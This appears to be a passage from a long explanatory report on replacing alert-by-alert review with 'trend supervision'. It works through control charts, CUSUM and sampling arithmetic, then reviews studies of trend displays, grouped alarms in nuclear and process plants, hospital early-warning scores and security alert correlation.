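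Drivers can't fool eye-tracking cameras as easily with a token gesture, but the cameras don't measure what a driver expects to happen. In test-track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept most drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it.

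Some companies have chosen to eliminate the supervisor's job. Google tested a partly automated car on its own employees in 2013, found some of them napping or putting on make-up at motorway speed, and switched to developing cars that need no driver, though remote staff still help such cars. Few researchers recommend eliminating the role. Cabrall and colleagues classified the advice in influential studies of how to keep supervisors engaged. Around 70% or more of it was to support people's understanding or redesign the task and its surroundings, and less than about 5% was to avoid the supervisory role altogether. The sample was bound to favour keeping the role, because researchers who oppose it seldom study how to keep supervisors engaged.

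## How supervising trends works and what it cannot detect

In trend supervision, a person still supervises the system but no longer handles most individual alerts. The easiest way to judge the idea is to follow one day's alerts through the process.

### One day's alerts

In the running example, the detector raises 509 alerts a day, about nine of them real, and judging them all takes a person 17 hours. Under trend supervision, the work goes in this order:

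1. Automation settles routine alerts by fixed rules and records what it did. It might retry a failed payment, or close an alert about a network scan that an administrator had scheduled.
2. Any case that could do severe or irreversible harm goes to a person at once.
3. Software turns the rest into counts, by type and by day.
4. At a fixed time, the supervisor looks at the counts, investigates any that have moved further than chance would explain, and reads a random sample of the cases that automation settled.
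5. The supervisor changes the rules to fit what turned up. If automation closed cases that it should have passed on, the escalation rule is too narrow. If one type of alert never matters, the detector can stop raising it.

Some alerts need a human response, but not from the supervisor. Smith (2021), in *Aviation industry safety advances can improve hospital alarm design*, reports a proposal from Ohio State University to send other staff the notices about dead batteries or a patient's request for water, so that nurses can concentrate on care.

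The nine real problems still have to be handled. If the 14 alerts that the detector grades "likely" go to a person, they include 4.3 of the real problems on average, and automation has to handle the other 4.7. This is acceptable if the automation's standard response, such as blocking a payment, is good enough when the alert is real and does little damage when it is false. Otherwise, trend supervision amounts to letting problems through and counting them afterwards.

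England has supervised hospital deaths in roughly this way since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how software at Imperial College London compares deaths with the expected number for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust. When deaths stay too high for too long, a person reviews the signal and usually writes to the trust's chief executive. The national regulator may then ask the trust to investigate, and staff there review the patients' notes.

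The system generated 860 alerts in nine and a half years. Cecil and colleagues followed 204 of them, of which the regulator pursued 154. Trusts found care that they could improve in 69% of the pursued cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Even 25% is a far higher precision than 1.8%. But these figures may overstate how well the system worked, because the study did not include a comparison with trusts that had received no alert. A typical investigation covered 24 patients, and anyone who reads that many sets of notes will often find something to improve. The process was also slow, with the letter going out a median of 15 weeks after the signal.

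### Why it should cause less fatigue

The benefits for the supervisor are predictions. They follow from experiments on watching displays and answering alerts, none of which tested this process.

A supervisor who decides the 14 escalated cases and reads a sample of 50 more handles 64 cases a day instead of 509, which takes a little over two hours. The nurses Bonafide filmed answered alarms more slowly after many needless ones, so a lighter load should help. Because 30% of the escalated cases are real, they are also worth more attention, and people answer alarms more often when more of them are true. The supervisor also chooses when to look, whereas in vigilance experiments the display sets the pace, and people miss more signals when events come faster.

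The prediction is weaker for the sample because real problems are rare in it. They make up only about 1% of the cases that automation settled, so a daily sample of 50 contains one every other day on average. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets about this rare, even without a long watch to tire them. Sampling shortens the search but gives no reason to expect a better hit rate, unless someone plants known problems among the sampled cases.

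The charts themselves could also bring back alert fatigue. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* warns that people may stop believing a chart that often gives false signals, as with any other alarm.

### Control charts

To tell whether a count has really changed, the supervisor needs to know how much it varies by chance. Without that knowledge, people tend to focus on the latest and most extreme points, according to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*. The physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation from changes worth investigating.

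For counts, the simplest assumption is that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. Daily totals then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) puts the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, λ:

limits = λ ± 3√λ

With an average of 509 alerts a day, the standard deviation is 22.6 and the limits are about 441 and 577, so a count of 590 needs an explanation but 540 does not.

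Counts will occasionally cross the limits even when nothing has changed. For readings that follow a bell curve, *Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) puts the chance at 0.27%, or one false signal in about 370 readings. On a daily chart, that is roughly one a year.

The lower limit can also reveal a failed sensor. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly. If one of five equally busy sensors fails, the average daily count drops from 509 to 407, and that day's count will almost certainly fall below the lower limit of 441. A person who judges alerts one at a time could easily miss the failure, because a failed sensor sends no alerts.

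Suppose alerts rise by 10% and stay there. The new average of 560 is still inside the limits, but each day has about a 24% chance of a count above the upper limit of 577. The average wait for a signal is therefore 1/0.24, or about four days. After a 5% rise, the daily chance is 3.4% and the average wait is 29 days.

Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen explain that the original charts were meant to detect large, sudden changes, and that engineers later added rules to catch smaller ones. One such rule treats eight successive counts on the same side of the average as a signal. In the example, it would detect a 5% rise after about 17 days instead of 29. But like every extra rule, it adds false signals, about one in every 255 readings, to those the limits already produce.

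### Cumulative sums

On Shewhart's basic chart each day's count stands alone, so three fairly high days in a row mean no more than one. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, C, of how far the daily counts exceed a reference value:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + X − k)

Here X is today's count and k is the reference value. The chart signals when C passes a limit, h. Because k lies above the ordinary average, C usually drops back to zero, and it takes a run of high counts to build it up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the value of k for detecting a rise in a Poisson average from λ₀ to λ₁:

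k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

For a rise from 509 to 560, k is 534. Setting h at about 51 gives one false signal in roughly 740 days, the same as the upper Shewhart limit alone. Suppose the counts on three successive days are 560, 548 and 571. All three lie inside the Shewhart limits, but C rises from 0 to 26, 40 and then 77, so it exceeds h and the CUSUM signals on the third day.

The table gives the average number of days until a signal, for charts with about the same rate of false signals:

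| Chart | 5% rise | 10% rise | 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, signal at 577 or more | 29 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| CUSUM for a 10% rise (k = 534, h = 51) | 11 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM for a 5% rise (k = 522, h = 98) | 8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

CUSUM charts have the greatest advantage over Shewhart charts when changes are small and lasting. *Example of a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, in JMP's statistical software manual, cites a 1976 finding that one form of CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart. Shewhart charts detect large jumps slightly faster, and Bourazas notes that people often run both.

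A 10% rise adds 51 alerts a day, so about 130 extra alerts arrive before the CUSUM signals and about 210 before the Shewhart chart does.

A signal shows only that the rate has probably changed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* advises investigators to check the data first. This is sensible, since half of the English hospital investigations found problems with how staff had coded patients' records.

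### One catastrophe among 509 alerts

If one extra alert tomorrow concerns a disaster, the count rises from 509 to 510. The difference is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, so no choice of limits could distinguish it from ordinary variation. If the detector misses the disaster, the count does not change.

Even a lasting increase in real problems is hard to detect from the total number of alerts, because the number of false alarms varies so much from day to day. If real problems doubled from 10 a day to 20, the detector would raise nine more alerts a day, and the average would go from 509 to 518. The Shewhart chart would take more than six months to signal, on average. A CUSUM designed for exactly that change would still need about 40 days.

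Charting confirmed problems would work much better. These average nine a day, which gives the chart an upper limit of 18, and if they doubled, a daily count would exceed that limit within two or three days. But someone would first have to establish which alerts are real, and trend supervision was supposed to save that work. A workable compromise is to count the escalated cases that prove to be real. These average about 4.3 a day, and if they doubled, the chart would signal after about four days.

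For rare events, JMP's *Control Charts for Attribute Data* describes a chart of the time between events, but this doesn't help much with catastrophes either. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, once in 100 days on average. A chart of the gaps between them, with the same chance of a false signal per reading as the upper Shewhart limit, would signal only when two incidents came within about three hours of each other. A CUSUM of the gaps would do better, but it would normally still need several incidents, and an organisation should act before that many catastrophes have happened.

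Protection against a single disaster therefore depends on the escalation rule, which someone must write before the disaster happens. One precaution is to escalate any case unlike those the system has handled before, although software may not recognise that a case is new. Escalation also takes time. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

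### Too many charts and the wrong limits

Most organisations keep more than one chart, so false signals add up. One daily chart gives about one a year, but 100 daily charts give one about every four days. England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths has many more charts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* puts the number of trusts at around 135, so with 122 diagnoses and procedures there could be more than 16,000 charts. The system's designers set the threshold so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Chance alone would then produce about 16 of the roughly 90 alerts that the system generates each year. With three-sigma limits and monthly readings, the same charts would produce about 44 false alerts a month.

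The limits also depend on alerts arriving independently, which they often don't. One network fault can set off alerts on several machines. If alerts in the example always came in groups of four, the standard deviation would be 45 instead of 22.6, and counts would fall outside 441 and 577 about one day in seven even when nothing was wrong. Widening the limits to 374 and 644 would prevent most of these false signals, but a 10% rise would then take about 27 days to detect instead of four.

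Clustering this strong is realistic. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, the variance in one set of data from 41 hospitals was 4.39 times what the simple model predicted. Several hospitals looked like outliers, but after the researchers corrected for the extra variance, only one still looked worse than expected. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* reports excess variation in Dutch intensive care deaths in every year from 2013 to 2023. Limits should therefore reflect the variation that actually occurs. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* applies a standard correction that does this, which matters most when samples are very large.

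Another problem is that busy days tend to follow busy days. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM that should produce a false signal once in 200 readings. With a correlation of 0.5 between each reading and the next, it produces one every 38 readings. The usual remedy is to predict each count from the ones before it and chart the prediction errors.

The limits also depend on an estimate of the ordinary average, which is unreliable when the baseline is short. After 20 days of counts, the estimate could easily be five too low. The upper limit would then be 571 instead of 577, which would double the rate of false signals on that side. The problem is worse for small counts. In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated a process that averaged one event in ten readings. Even after 1,000 baseline readings, the average time between false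 signals varied widely from one chart to another. Their method sets more cautious limits. When they applied it to past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in returning travellers, it detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. That result relied on some prior knowledge of the disease, and a supervisor may not have comparable knowledge of a new system.

### What totals leave out

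A total can stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. Suppose 409 of the 509 daily alerts concern logins and the other 100 concern data leaving the network. If the data alerts rise to 150 while a software update removes 50 of the login alerts, the total is still 509. A separate chart of the data alerts, with limits of 70 and 130, would show the rise almost immediately.

Splitting the counts into categories can help, but a smaller count has to change by a larger percentage to produce a signal. An average of 509 has control limits 13% above and below it, while an average of 100 has limits 30% above and below. If a type of alert averages five a day, a doubling takes more than three days on average to produce a signal. More categories also mean more charts, and so more false signals. The best categories are probably those in which a single cause would affect most of the alerts at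 once, such as alerts from one supplier or software version.

A more basic limitation is that control charts detect only change. A chart's limits are calculated from the system's own past performance, so a detector that has missed one problem in ten since it was installed can have a steady chart. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* makes a similar point about comparing hospitals, where one inside the limits may still be performing badly.

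When a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, it makes sense to chart how much work the automation is doing as well as the result. For example, if a pump has to run longer each day to hold the same pressure, its daily run time will show a trend that the pressure doesn't.

### What a sample can establish

The random sample is partly meant to find errors that have never appeared in the counts, and it works well for common ones. If automation wrongly closes 5% of the alerts it settles, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one wrongly closed alert.

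Rare errors are a different matter. If each case has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that n cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit on p = 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster. For 300 cases without an error, the rule gives the 1% limit mentioned earlier, so a supervisor who finds nothing wrong in 300 of the 9,490 unflagged events could still be missing as many as 95 problems a day. There is actually one a day, and the sample has a 3% chance of including it. To lower the limit to two a day, the supervisor would have to check more than 14,000 cases without finding an error, which would take about 470 hours.

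Most detectors give each event a score, and many misses fall just below the threshold, so it helps to check the unflagged events with the highest scores. In the bell-curve model behind the example, the top 500 or so unflagged events contain half of the missed problems. Checking 300 of those would find a miss on about 30% of days, ten times as often as checking 300 unflagged events at random. It would not find a problem to which the detector gave a very low score, so part of the sample should still be random.

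### The problem of a quiet display

The main objection to trend supervision is that it makes people wait for rare signals, which is the kind of work they do worst. The chart of a process that is working well stays within its limits for months. Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible to monitor for unlikely abnormalities in this way. Replacing frequent false alarms with a chart that rarely signals a problem could therefore replace alert fatigue with the vigilance decrement and complacency.

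It is best to have software watch the charts instead of a person. Software can apply the limits or the CUSUM to every count and call a person when the result crosses a limit, as Bainbridge also recommended. The supervisor then looks at the charts at set times, for a few minutes, to settle particular questions. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) describes such an arrangement in French surgical departments. Staff put up new charts in the operating room every quarter, and over two years each department held an average of seven meetings about them, lasting 54 minutes each. Such a schedule leaves hardly any time for attention to decline within a session.

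This answers the part of the objection about long watches but does less about complacency. Someone who has attended 20 reviews where nothing was wrong has good reason to expect the same at the next one, and may skim it. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a signature on a weekly report is poor evidence that anyone read it. Requiring each review to end in a decision, such as whether to keep or change a particular rule, may help.

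The change detector can also fail, and a failed detector produces no signals, just as a working one might in a quiet week. Organisations can test it by adding 100 artificial alerts to a copy of the day's data and checking that the resulting count of about 609 produces a signal and that the right person receives it. This tests only the existing charts, so the supervisor depends on the sample and on complaints from outside to find patterns that nobody thought to chart.

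### Choosing between trends and single cases

For any type of alert, a rough calculation can show whether a person should judge each one. It is worthwhile if

precision × reviewer's hit rate × harm prevented > cost of a review

The harm prevented is the difference in harm between acting on a real problem now and leaving it to automation, with any correction coming later. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alert and recognises eight out of nine real problems, reviewing all 509 alerts is worthwhile only if catching a problem saves more than about two hours of work. The saving needed is eight minutes for alerts graded "likely" and more than eight hours for those graded "unlikely".

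Trend supervision therefore suits large numbers of similar events whose effects people can easily reverse. If a billing system charges some customers twice, a refund corrects each case, and the organisation mainly needs to discover that double charges have risen by 10%. A person who reads the cases one by one may not notice the rise, because each case looks the same as it did last month. Slow drift in a sensor or a supplier's quality is similar. The organisation also needs a fairly stable baseline and must be able to tolerate the extra cases that accumulate before a chart signals, about 130 in the example.

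Single-case review is better when one error can kill someone or cause irreversible damage, because such cases need a decision before the action and a chart provides information only afterwards. It is also better when the cases differ so much that counting them together means little, or when an opponent is trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the chart's limits can make a few extra intrusions a day and stay within those limits indefinitely.

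Small systems rarely need trend supervision. With five alerts a day, a control chart is too insensitive to be much use, and a person can read all five in ten minutes.

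## What studies of trend displays and grouped alarms found

A decisive test of trend supervision would use one stream of events in which the researchers knew every real problem. The same people would judge every alert in some weeks and supervise trends in others. The researchers would count the problems each method missed, including those the detector never flagged, and measure how long each problem lasted before somebody acted. They would also need to test for fatigue, for instance by checking whether people answered identical test alerts more slowly in the last week than in the first.

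No published trial appears to have compared trend supervision with judging every alert. One obstacle is that such a trial would need many real problems. In the running example, a person who judges every alert misses one in nine of the real problems the detector flags. If trend supervision missed twice as many, researchers would need about 170 real problems under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At nine a day, that would take 19 days per method. For disasters that happen once in 100 days, it would take more than 46 years per method, so researchers would have to plant simulated ones.

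The closest work on this subject is *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013), which discusses trend-based monitoring for supervisors in process control and military command. Most display experiments only add graphs of past readings, group related alarms or leave some out, and the person still has to deal with the alarms. These experiments can therefore test parts of trend supervision, but they don't test replacing single alerts with trends.

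### Operators who adapt their own displays

Experienced operators already follow trends without being told to. *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), by Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns, describes how they do it. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal operation at two Canadian plants, one with almost entirely hard-wired instruments and one with somewhat more computer technology.

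The operators' main difficulty was working out which of the many changes on their panels mattered, rather than spotting a faint sign on a quiet display. An alarm that means trouble at full power, for example, may mean nothing while a pump is out for maintenance. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, concludes that this kind of monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task.

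Operators at both plants reworked their displays to make the job easier, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes, made important readings stand out and created information the designers had not provided. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* lists similar examples from control rooms. Operators clear or disable alarms, compare a reading with the same reading on another reactor, and leave doors open or put up sticky notes as reminders. They also change an alarm's set point, the value at which it sounds, so that it goes off earlier. The operators Mumaw and colleagues studied also called up trend graphs of readings they wanted to follow.

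Operators can turn an alarm into a personal reminder by moving its set point. An operator who expects a tank to fill over the next hour can set the alarm to sound at three quarters full and do something else until then. So these operators used single alarms and trends together, and chose the alarms to suit what they expected to happen. The danger is that the next shift may not know that someone has moved or disabled an alarm.

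The researchers did not count missed problems, so the study can't show that the strategies work. It gives a reason to doubt that laboratory vigilance curves apply directly to skilled operators, who spend much of a shift looking for particular things. A later field study from the same research programme, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, followed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a plant with more automation and more computer displays. It found that they adjusted how they worked to keep their workload manageable, and that computer-based control rooms demanded more knowledge of the interface. Operators have to know which graph to call up on a screen, whereas they can see every gauge on an old panel by walking past it.

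### Trend graphs, forecasts and overview screens

In one experiment with a simulated power plant, people responded to faults faster when the display showed past trends, whether or not it also predicted future readings. This is direct evidence that trends can help people handle faults faster, but it doesn't address fatigue.

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested what alarm forecasts add to graphs of past readings. Sixty-one chemical engineering students watched a simulated refinery unit and tried to identify which of six faults had occurred. Each student worked both with and without a display that predicted alarms, and could open those graphs in both conditions. The forecasts gave an average of 28 seconds' notice.

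Students reached a diagnosis in 124 seconds on average with forecasts and 144 seconds without. Their accuracy did not improve, averaging 0.65 with forecasts and 0.70 without on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could explain. The result makes sense, because students with forecasts saw the same alarms sooner but got no new information about the cause.

The weaker students may even have done worse with forecasts. Among the 20 with the lowest total scores, average accuracy fell from 0.46 without forecasts to 0.29 with them, and the average number of readings they clicked on before answering fell from 5.8 to 3.8. They may have settled on an explanation too early. But the drop in accuracy is unreliable evidence because Adhitya and colleagues selected this group by its scores after the experiment.

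Overview displays, which show the state of a whole plant on a large screen, are a more common way to help people see patterns. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, tested two of them with 25 licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Each operator answered questions about the plant's readings using the overview alone, the ordinary workstation screens alone, and both together.

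The first overview matched the design of the workstation screens. Twelve operators answered 90% of the questions correctly, in an average of nine seconds, and neither figure differed significantly between conditions. The second overview used different colours and a separate tile for each part of the plant. The 13 operators who tried it were least accurate when they had both displays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the displays overloaded the operators or divided their attention. The second group also included operators from a different type of reactor, who took twice as long to answer, so the two overviews are difficult to compare.

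The experiment gave overview displays little chance to help. Their most plausible advantage is that people can see everything without searching through screens, but the researchers had already opened all the necessary screens. A question such as "What is the total flow?" also tells the operator where to look, and supervisors usually miss a failure because they have no such prompt.

The design of an overview may also matter. In an experiment comparing three kinds of overview for refinery control rooms, a surface chart led to better detection and faster responses than the other two, though people's awareness of the plant's state did not differ significantly. The result helps designers choose among these overviews, but it cannot show that any of them is better than an alarm list.

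### Grouping alarms during a plant upset

A nuclear control room can present alarms as a list of messages, as a board of tiles in fixed positions, or as marks on a diagram of the plant. Tiles and diagrams group alarms by system, so an operator can see where the trouble is. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) compares three arrangements: tiles alone, a few tiles with a message list, and alarms built into diagrams of the plant. Six two-person crews of professional operators each went through 16 simulated disturbances, for 96 trials in all. Some conditions also removed about half or three quarters of the alarms.

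Every crew detected every disturbance and handled it effectively. The researchers measured plant performance and the operators' actions, awareness and workload, and found few significant differences. They used a lenient threshold for significance and ran many tests, so some of those differences may be due to chance. They attributed the modest effects to well-designed alarm systems and to operators adapting how they gathered information to each display. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not show that one display improves detection because every crew caught every problem, and six crews were too few to reveal small differences in anything else.

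The operators' preferences were much clearer. Eight of the 12 liked the combination of tiles and messages best, and ten preferred the largest cut in alarms. They stopped using the message lists when alarms came fast, because the lists took too long to read and ran onto further pages. Early in a disturbance they wanted to know where the alarms were, which the tiles showed, but later they wanted the order in which the alarms had come, which only the list showed.

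A display that groups alarms by place therefore hides their order, while a list doesn't show where they occurred. Operators also disliked that the diagrams showed some alarms only on detailed screens below the overview, which they had to open to see them. Nobody missed a disturbance as a result, but a crew with less time to look might have.

The largest test of grouped alarms with working operators took place at Sasol's synthetic fuels complex in Secunda, South Africa. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes how 45 console operators from four plants handled six simulated alarm floods, each lasting eight to ten minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, eleven times the rate that counts as a flood. Only about 30 of those 110 alarms were distinct, and the rest were repeats.

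The researchers compared three displays. The first was the usual chronological list, on which alarms slide down the screen as the operator tries to read them. The second put a summary above the list, with a column of alarm symbols for each area of the plant. The third arranged each area's symbols from left to right in time order, much like a trend graph, so it showed both where alarms occurred and in what order. Operators had to say where each problem was, which alarms mattered most and what had gone wrong, but they did not have to run the plant.

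All the operators also learned a strategy that worked with any of the displays. They were to pick one area from the summary, filter the list to that area's alarms, look for a pattern, report the problem and then acknowledge all the area's alarms together. Those who followed the strategy more closely scored better, and following it helped more with the time-based display than with the list. Chemical Processing reports significant correlations but not their size.

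The correlations don't prove that the strategy caused the better scores. The researchers taught it to everyone, and the operators who took it up may have been the more capable ones. Many operators returned to their old habits and used all three displays as a single long list. Some of them believed they were doing better that way, because they were aware of fewer alarms and did not know what they had missed. Asking supervisors whether a new display has helped them may therefore mislead, since they can feel more in control when they see fewer alarms, even if more problems are going unanswered.

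One control room then kept the time-based display for three months. All the operators at one of its two consoles chose to use it, as did half of those at the other. The pilot did not test whether they missed fewer problems with it. Honeywell had an interest in a good result. One of the four people who reported the trial had worked there during the trial, and Sasol adopted a version of the display built on Honeywell's control system.

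In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested the ordinary list and the time-based display with 24 certified operators. When operators used the time-based display with the strategy of focusing on one area, they responded to more process events and gave fewer false responses than with the list. The researchers credit the training and the display together, so a plant that installs the display without the training should not expect the same improvement.

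Grouping may help partly by giving people more time. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 volunteers pick out target messages. The volunteers did better when a message came every four or eight seconds than when one came every second. Raising the share of targets from 2% to 10% made no detectable difference, but with five people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

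### Graphs at the bedside

Hospital monitors mostly check each vital sign separately against its limits. Smith reports that engineers from healthcare, aviation, nuclear power and the military concluded in a series of meetings that alarms should help nurses understand the patient as well as prompt single responses. Several trials have tested displays built on similar ideas.

In 2006 Blake Wachter and colleagues tested 19 clinicians on a patient simulator, with either ordinary monitors alone or the monitors plus a picture of the lungs whose shapes and colours changed when breathing went wrong. The picture grouped several readings but did not show their history. Of four breathing emergencies, clinicians with the picture recognised and treated two faster (a blocked breathing tube and air trapped in the lungs), and they reported a lower workload in both. They were not significantly faster in the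 other two. A picture presumably helps most when it gives a distinctive shape to a fault that the clinician would otherwise have to work out from separate numbers.

Shilo Anders and colleagues (2012) compared graphs of patients' readings with the usual tables in a study of 32 intensive care nurses. The nurses noticed more abnormal readings with the graphs, and their workload was about the same. Nurses at the hospital where the designers developed the display did better than those elsewhere, so a hospital that buys such a display ready-made may gain less. The nurses examined a patient's record and reported what was abnormal, which is much closer to a scheduled review of trends than to answering alarms during a shift.

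Better detection in a simulator does not necessarily help patients. In a randomised trial in Edinburgh, published in 1998, Steve Cunningham and colleagues found that showing staff computerised trends of newborn babies' vital signs did not measurably improve the babies' outcomes. Staff already had ordinary monitors and examined the babies often, so the trends may have added little to what they knew.

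A larger trial, reported by Joseph Moorman and colleagues in 2011, had a more encouraging result. It included 3,003 babies of very low birth weight in nine American intensive care units. Software monitored each baby's heartbeat for a loss of normal variation and for brief slowings, which often appear before other signs of a blood infection, and combined them into one score for the risk of infection. Staff could see the score for a randomly chosen half of the babies and decided for themselves how to respond.

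Of the babies whose figure was visible, 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies. This is the strongest evidence that following a pattern in a patient's readings can save lives, but it is not conclusive. The confidence interval for the fall in deaths nearly included no effect, and the trial's main measure, days alive without a ventilator, did not improve significantly. Some of the researchers also had a financial stake in the company that made the monitor. The display did not replace the ordinary alarms, which kept sounding for both groups.

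### Early-warning scores

An early-warning score combines several vital signs into one number. Britain's National Early Warning Score gives points for breathing rate, oxygen level, use of extra oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness. A total of five or more calls for an urgent review by a doctor. Under the original rules, a score of three for any single sign does too.

Two patients show why the rules include both:

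| Sign | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 22 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen level | 95% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Pulse | 98 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | 37.0 °C | 0 |
| Other signs | Normal | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

None of patient A's readings is extreme, so alarms on single signs with wide limits would not sound. The total shows that four signs are slightly abnormal at once. Patient B has one very abnormal reading, which can't be seen from the total. A hospital that called doctors only for totals of five or more would leave patient B to the nurses.

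In a 2015 analysis of about 940,000 sets of hospital observations, Stuart Jarvis and colleagues found that calling a doctor for any single score of three, as well as for totals of five or more, would have increased doctors' work by 40%. The extra calls would have increased advance detection of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or one more every 11 days.

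This is the clearest measurement of what grouping can hide. Jarvis and colleagues thought the benefit too small for the extra work and warned of alarm fatigue, though they didn't measure it. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what else the doctors would be doing. One additional cardiac arrest every 11 days is a lot if a visit could have prevented it. A hospital might avoid having to choose between the two rules by keeping the immediate call only for the most dangerous single signs. A sudden loss of consciousness, for example, is presumably more dangerous than some other signs that also score three points.

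Scores have also been tested in working hospitals. Christopher Parshuram and colleagues published the largest trial in children in 2018. It covered 144,539 discharges from 21 hospitals in seven countries, which either introduced a score with a chart and recommended responses or carried on as before. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals, the odds of death were nearly the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.01), but few children die in hospital, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Hospitals with the score had about 23% fewer episodes in which children became critically ill before reaching intensive care, which suggests that staff acted earlier.

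In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues described a system in northern California that comes closer to separating supervision from the flow of alerts. Software calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating and sent alerts to specially trained nurses at a remote site instead of to the ward nurses. The remote nurses contacted the ward's rapid-response staff when they thought it necessary. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the system was running and 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system. The hospitals adopted it at different times and not at random, so other improvements could explain part of the difference. The remote nurses still had to read every alert, but they had no bedside patients to care for at the same time.

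A single score does not show how a patient's condition is changing. Two patients can both score four when one has risen from zero overnight and the other has been at four for a week. To follow the trend, staff have to compare the score with earlier ones, and the trials of scores did not separately test how much that comparison adds.

### Grouping security alerts into incidents

A single break-in can set off dozens of alerts because a detector may separately flag each step, such as scanning a network, guessing a password, copying files and moving to another machine. Correlation software groups these alerts into one incident by shared addresses or accounts, timing, or known attack sequences. Seeing the whole sequence gives an analyst more evidence than seeing a failed login alone.

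Fredrik Valeur and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published an early independent test of alert correlation in 2004. They ran several correlation steps in sequence on well-known intrusion datasets and measured how much each step reduced the number of alerts. They did not test analysts. The steps did reduce alerts, but by amounts that depended heavily on the dataset, so a figure from one organisation's network is a poor guide to what another will get.

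Thijs van Ede and colleagues came closer to trend supervision in 2022 with a system called DeepCASE. For each security event, the software examines what happened on the same machine shortly before. It groups events with similar histories, and an analyst inspects a few examples from each group and rates the danger of that group. The software automatically gives later events the rating of the group they fit, and sends events that fit no group to the analyst.

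On real data, the system handled 86.7% of events automatically and cut the cases needing inspection by 90.5%. It underestimated the danger in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Several of the researchers worked for security companies, so the test was not wholly independent of the industry, but it measured errors as well as the reduction in workload.

An error rate of 0.001% can still matter when attacks are rare. Axelsson's example network produces a million records a day, about 20 of them from an intrusion, so that rate would mean ten errors a day. If all ten fell on intrusion records, the system would underrate half of them. The published figure doesn't show that this happens, and a few records may be enough to reveal an attack. The useful figure is therefore the share of real attacks that the software underrates, not the share of all events.

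Grouping can also hide an attack. If a group of 100 similar events contains one real intrusion and the analyst looks at ten, there is a 90% chance of missing it. The analyst then rates the whole group harmless, and later events that resemble it get the same rating. An attacker who knows how the grouping works will try to make the intrusion look like routine activity, such as a scheduled backup.

Both studies measured workload by counting alerts or cases, and neither measured how quickly analysts worked or how tired they became. A grouped incident can take much longer to investigate than a single alert. If the number of cases falls by 90% but each takes five times as long, total investigation time falls by only 50%.

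### Why the results differ

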